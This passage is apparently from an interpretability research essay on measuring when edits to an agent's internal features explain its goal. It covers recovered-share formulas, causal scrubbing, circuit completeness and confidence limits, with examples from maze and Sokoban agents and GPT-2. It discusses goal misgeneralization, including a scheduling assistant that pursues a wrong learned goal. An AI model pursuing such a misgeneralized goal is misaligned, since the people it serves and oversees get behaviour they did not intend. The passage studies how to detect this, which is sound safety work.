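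To measure a ceiling here, the team would need to change the level so that the desired move became the best one, for example by adding a wall. They could then count how often the unedited agent made that move in the changed level, and resample the box-movement channels from the changed level into the original. If resampling produced the move as often as changing the level did, the known channels would probably be enough to control that move.

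The team also has a way to test competition between plans. In a level with two equally good routes, they set to zero the weights through which the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes remained active. Doing the same during an edit would show whether the old plan was suppressing the new one. The test should check whether the new plan stays active, because an agent with two active plans might still choose the old one.

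Bush and colleagues' results at high doses are the best evidence of disruption, but their results at low doses suggest that some edits were incomplete. Editing an extra square at the original dose could show which problem limited their main results. An improvement would favour missing parts of the plan, and a decline would favour disruption. The answer could differ between layers.

A strong rival or an inability to replan seems less likely to explain most failures to redirect a box. In all five published examples where a wall appeared across a box's planned route, the agent found another route. Because these examples were selected, they don't establish the ceiling on successful redirection, but they suggest it is fairly high. If it were close to 100 percent, most of the 19-point shortfall for box routes in layer 3 would come from missing features or disruption.

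The existing runs may also contain evidence about disruption. Bush and colleagues counted as failures both levels the agent solved by the short route and levels it left unsolved. An agent that ignored the edit would usually take the short route, while one whose planning had broken down would often leave the level unsolved. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would show how many could be due to disruption, without any new edits.

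## What success rate would justify calling a goal explained

Even researchers who know why an edit sometimes fails have to decide how often it must succeed before they call the agent's goal explained. The simplest rule would be a fixed threshold, such as a 90 percent success rate.

A shared threshold would make results easier to compare and give a team a point at which to stop looking for more features. Choosing it before the experiment would also keep the team from deciding afterwards that whatever rate they got was good enough. But a team can pass a threshold without learning much about the goal. Edits to the Sokoban agent's next-action channels worked 99.7 percent of the time because they nearly amounted to choosing the action. The same rate can also mean different things in different agents, depending on what each agent does without the edit and how it responds to the real goal.

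### The recovered share

The recovered share corrects for both. If E is the edit's success rate, F the floor and C the ceiling, then

recovered share = (E − F) / (C − F)

Suppose an edit sends an agent to a chosen place in 60 percent of environments. The agent goes there 30 percent of the time without the edit, and 70 percent of the time when the real goal is there. The recovered share, meaning the fraction of the real goal's influence that the edit reproduces, is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 75 percent. If those two comparison rates were 0 and 100 percent instead, the same 60 percent success rate would give a recovered share of only 60 percent.

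The share is harder to measure than a plain success rate because it combines three uncertain numbers. If researchers measured each rate in a separate set of 100 environments, the 75 percent would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 environments each, the margin would be about 9 points. The margin also grows as the floor and ceiling get closer together, because the formula divides by the gap between them.

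A higher share isn't always better. If the floor were 30 percent and the real goal succeeded in 70 percent of environments, an oversized dose that succeeded in 80 percent would have a share of 125 percent, but it would no longer be matching the real goal's effect.

### Failing in the same environments

Even a recovered share of exactly 100 percent is not enough to call a goal explained, because the edit and the real goal can succeed in different environments. Suppose each succeeds in 70 of the same 100 environments, so the recovered share is 100 percent. The edit might work in all 30 environments where the agent ignores the real goal, but in only 40 of the 70 where the agent follows it. The two would then have opposite results in 60 environments.

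If the edit really gives the agent the goal, the agent should fail in the same environments, and end up in the same wrong places, as when researchers move the real goal. For example, if a mouse would go to the corner instead of the real cheese in some mazes, but stops halfway in those mazes after the edit, then the edit hasn't reproduced the behavior that real cheese would cause.

Perfect agreement is an unreasonable standard for an agent that samples its actions. If an agent followed the real goal with probability 0.7 in every environment, two identical runs would have the same outcome only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers can run the real-goal condition twice and treat the agreement between those runs as the highest success rate to expect. They can also compare the action probabilities directly, which removes the sampling noise.

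### Counting a predicted failure as a match

Interpretability researchers use a similar score called interchange intervention accuracy. They write a causal model, a small program whose variables stand for what the network supposedly represents. They then make the same swap in the program and the network, and check whether the outputs match.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate this with addition. Their causal model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If the experimenter copies the carry from the second sum into the first, the program's answer changes from 42 to 32. They then copy the matching activations in the language model and see whether it also answers 32. The score is

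interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps

A causal model could match an agent's behavior in 100 percent of runs even if the agent follows an edited goal in only 70 percent of them. For example, a causal model of the maze agent might have the mouse go to the cheese unless the cheese is more than ten steps from the route to the corner. If swapped activations put the cheese 20 steps from that route and the mouse goes to the corner, the model has correctly predicted that the edit would fail to redirect the mouse. A causal model without the corner would predict this run incorrectly.

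Mueller and colleagues exclude inputs that the language model answers incorrectly, though they mention extending the method to explain failures. Excluding environments where an agent ignores its real goal would be a bigger loss, because a competing drive is easiest to see there.

Scores in the benchmark vary widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method scored 65 percent for the carry in its best layer. For the answer to a multiple-choice science question, the best score was 100 percent, but the answer is an easy variable to match because it is also the model's output.

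### Explanations that cover only some inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an accuracy of 70 percent would mean that the causal model is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading description of the network.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then tested several causal models in each layer. Each causal model stored one value, such as the first number or the sum of the first two. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had added them all. In between, every causal model was only partly accurate, except one that was perfect in all the layers. That model, which they call the trivial model, stored the finished sum and so didn't describe how the network had reached it.

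An explanation with no content can get a perfect score, which is a strong argument against judging explanations by accuracy alone. An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks the match.

One proposed alternative is to combine causal models. Each input goes to a causal model that works for it, and any left over go to the trivial model. The combination is scored on faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy, and strength, which is the share of inputs that did not go to the trivial model. Researchers can make an explanation more faithful by sending more inputs to the trivial model, but they then have to report how many they sent there.

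In a second task, GPT-2 small worked out whether logical expressions were true or false. There were only 64 possible inputs. With perfect faithfulness, single causal models covered at most half of them, while two of the combinations covered 75 and 88 percent. When Pîslar and colleagues required a faithfulness of only 80 percent, every causal model covered all the inputs. A threshold of 80 percent would have accepted them all. (With two possible answers, random guessing would match half the time. If that is the floor, 80 percent is a recovered share of only 60 percent.)

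Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to causal models after seeing which swaps worked. That is acceptable when the researchers can test all 64 inputs, but an agent may face any number of new levels, so an explanation of its behavior needs a rule for choosing the causal model in advance. A plausible rule for the Sokoban agent is to use the agent-movement channels for walking and the box-movement channels for pushing. If this rule is right, two accurate explanations, one for each kind of move, would replace a single explanation that works 53 percent of the time.

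### Scrubbing away everything else

These swaps test the part of the network that an explanation mentions. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, also tests whether the explanation has left anything out. Researchers specify what information each part of the network uses, and replace each part's activations with ones from a random input that has the same value for that information. Activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any input. Researchers make these replacements throughout the network at once, and if the explanation is right, performance should barely change.

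For the maze agent, this would be a stricter version of holding the eleven channels fixed while the real cheese moves. The eleven channels' activations would come from a different maze with the cheese in its original location, and the other 117 channels' activations would come from the original maze with the cheese moved. If the eleven channels carry all the layer's information about the cheese, the mouse should still respond to the cheese's original location.

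Redwood Research scored explanations on a scale similar to the recovered share, where 100 percent is the intact network's performance and 0 is its performance with randomly shuffled answers. They began with a claim about which attention heads matter in a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Adding a detailed account of how some of those heads work gave a score of 88 percent, adding a different account gave 84 percent, and adding both gave 72 percent. A more specific explanation allows more replacements and so has more chances to be wrong, which means a fixed threshold would favour vague explanations.

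In another network, the first explanation of how it continues repeated text recovered only 35 percent of performance. A revised explanation that included more routes for the information recovered 86 percent.

One author later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent. Below that, they thought an incomplete explanation might be good enough for making AI safe or might be useless, and they could not tell which from the score. They suggested checking whether an explanation helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

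In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a practical test of this kind on tools for reading language models' activations. They asked AI agents with these tools to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The agents did no better than others that had only read the transcript.

Causal scrubbing also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If the cheese is always in the corner square, the "cheese" explanation and the "corner" explanation allow the same replacements and get the same score. So even a perfect score in the training mazes would not show whether the agent pursues the cheese or the corner, which is the question in goal misgeneralization.

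### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation can also reproduce an agent's behaviour while missing a backup mechanism that does the same job. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with three criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, meaning the part of the network that supposedly performs it. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of the heads outside it with averages.

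Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. Wang and colleagues call the circuit faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The full model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model also behave alike after researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

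|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a maze agent stores the cheese's location in two places, either of which is enough to reach the cheese 90 percent of the time, and researchers have found only one. The part they found works as well as the full network, so it is faithful. When they remove it from both, the circuit has no cheese signal left and reaches the cheese perhaps 20 percent of the time, by luck. The full network still reaches it 90 percent of the time. The difference of 70 points reveals the missing copy.

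The minimality test checks for the opposite mistake, including components that do nothing. A component passes if removing it changes the margin once some set of the other components has been removed. All the heads in the circuit passed, although some changed the margin by only about 1 percent of its original value.

Completeness was much harder to achieve. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads, the circuit and the model still behaved similarly. But when they searched for damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, the difference between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original margin. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the main one, but even random removals showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

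The maze agent's eleven channels have only 2,048 subsets, so researchers could test every one, whereas a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, too many to test. Researchers could remove a channel's cheese signal by replacing its activations with those from a run on the same maze without cheese. They could run the eleven channels as a circuit by doing the same to the other 117.

### How benchmarks score circuits

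Mueller and colleagues score a circuit's faithfulness with a formula of the same form as the recovered share:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to the altered input, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. So f is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model.

The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections up to all of them, and plots f against size instead of setting a pass mark. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model.

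*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition that used the benchmark's private test inputs. On the Mary-and-John task, one method's area under the curve was 3.20 for Gemma-2. On average, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, probably because they left out components that oppose that name. An explanation of a goal should be judged by the other score, which also counts too strong a response as an error.

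For GPT-2 on the same task, the best circuits had an area of 0.02 between the curve and 1, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But small circuits count very little toward the area. If every circuit with less than 2 percent of the connections recovered nothing and every larger one matched the model perfectly, the area would also be 0.02. So an area that low doesn't show that a very small circuit is enough to match the model.

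Mueller and colleagues note that nobody knows the best possible score for a realistic network, so they also trained a network to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a connection inside that circuit above one outside it 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Scores also depend on the test inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-2 circuits containing 5 percent of the model's connections on variants of the Mary-and-John task. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.33 on sentences with two people and −0.18 on sentences with three.

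### How many trials are enough?

An edit that never fails in 300 independent trials could still have a failure rate of about 1 percent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing none does not show that a treatment can't cause them. Likewise, a perfect record in a few tests, such as the Heist agent's when the student set three arms of the maze to zero, does not show that an edit can't fail.

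The rule assumes independent trials, but the 200 levels of each type that Bush and colleagues used came from only 25 designs in eight orientations. If r is the correlation between outcomes in two orientations of the same design, the levels are worth about

200 / (1 + 7r)

independent ones, or 44 if r is 0.5. For box routes in layer 3, where edits succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, the margin of error would be between about 5 and 16 percentage points, depending on r. Bush and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but this measures how much the results varied between five trained probes. It does not cover the choice of levels. Testing new designs would reduce the uncertainty more reliably than testing further variations on the same 25.

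### Four claims and the evidence for each

"We have found the agent's goal" can mean several things, which need different evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use ideas from causal inference to separate such claims. They distinguish observing activations from changing them, and point out that a claim about what would have happened in a particular case, had the activations been different, needs further assumptions about what else stays the same.

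Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could read roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. For example, "the circuit" suggests there is only one, when an experiment may have shown only that changing the one it tested affects the output.

For goals, four claims are worth keeping apart.

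| Claim about a feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It is a handle on the agent's behaviour | Edits redirect the agent clearly more often than random edits of the same size |
| It contributes to the goal | Resampling from runs with the goal elsewhere redirects the agent, resampling with the goal in the same place does not, and removing the feature weakens the agent's pursuit of the goal |
| It is the goal's main carrier in the tested environments | In new environments, the recovered share is close to 100 percent and failures match those with the real goal; the agent mostly stops responding to a moved goal when researchers hold the feature fixed |
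| It is part of a complete account | The account also predicts which drive will win in new kinds of environments, and passes the completeness test for every subset that researchers can find |

Showing that a steering direction influences an agent's goal doesn't require any particular success rate. A rate of 10 percent is enough if random edits work 1 percent of the time and the sample is large. But Joshi and colleagues would want to see the direction work on other kinds of input and affect only the intended concept before concluding that the model represents that concept.

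Showing that a feature contributes to the goal requires evidence that editing it can redirect the agent and that removing it weakens the agent's pursuit of the goal. Redirection shows that the feature can be sufficient, but the agent might pursue the goal just as well without it. In the maze, the resampling and zeroing results show that the eleven channels contribute, but real cheese attracts the agent more strongly than edits to the channels do, which counts against calling them the main carrier of the goal.

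A numerical threshold is most useful for the claim that the identified features are the main carrier of the goal. Before testing, a team could choose the environments, the unit of success and a threshold of, say, 90 percent, then require the recovered share to exceed that threshold even at the low end of its margin of error. The exact number is a convention, but setting it in advance would prevent the team from adjusting it to fit the result.

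No success rate is enough to show that a goal has been completely explained, and a low rate doesn't rule out a complete explanation. An edit that worked 60 percent of the time could be part of one if researchers could attribute every failure to a competing drive and predict when that drive would control the agent's behavior. Claiming that no other mechanism exists is harder still because, as Joshi and colleagues note, researchers must say which alternatives they are considering and then rule them out.

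### When the last one percent matters

An explanation that fails in 1 percent of cases may be missing something trivial, or it may be wrong in every case of one important kind. Suppose a scheduling assistant like the one Shah and colleagues describe arranges 990 meetings in ordinary times and 10 during a pandemic. The explanation "it arranges meetings where Alice prefers" is right for 99 percent of the meetings but wrong for the 10 during the pandemic, which are the ones that show the assistant has learned the wrong goal.

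Wang and colleagues found a weakness in GPT-2 small that was concentrated in one kind of passage. The circuit they identified detects which of two names appears twice and chooses the other, so they added a sentence that made both names appear twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent on ordinary passages. When the added sentence instead repeated the name that already appeared twice, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. If one passage in a hundred were of the difficult kind, the overall error rate would rise only from 0.7 to about 0.9 percent.

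Although their explanation was incomplete, they could still use it to decide where to look. They admit that someone could have found these passages without it, and that they do not fully understand what the model does with them.

Random testing is a poor way to find such cases. A situation that occurs in one environment out of 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of being absent from 300 random environments. Researchers therefore need to create the important situations deliberately, especially those where the intended goal and a likely rival lead to different actions, and report a success rate for each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule for trials without failures applies to side effects in subgroups of patients, and it applies to these situations too. Each situation needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to rule out a failure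 rate above 1 percent. Ten such trials would only rule out a rate above about 26 percent.
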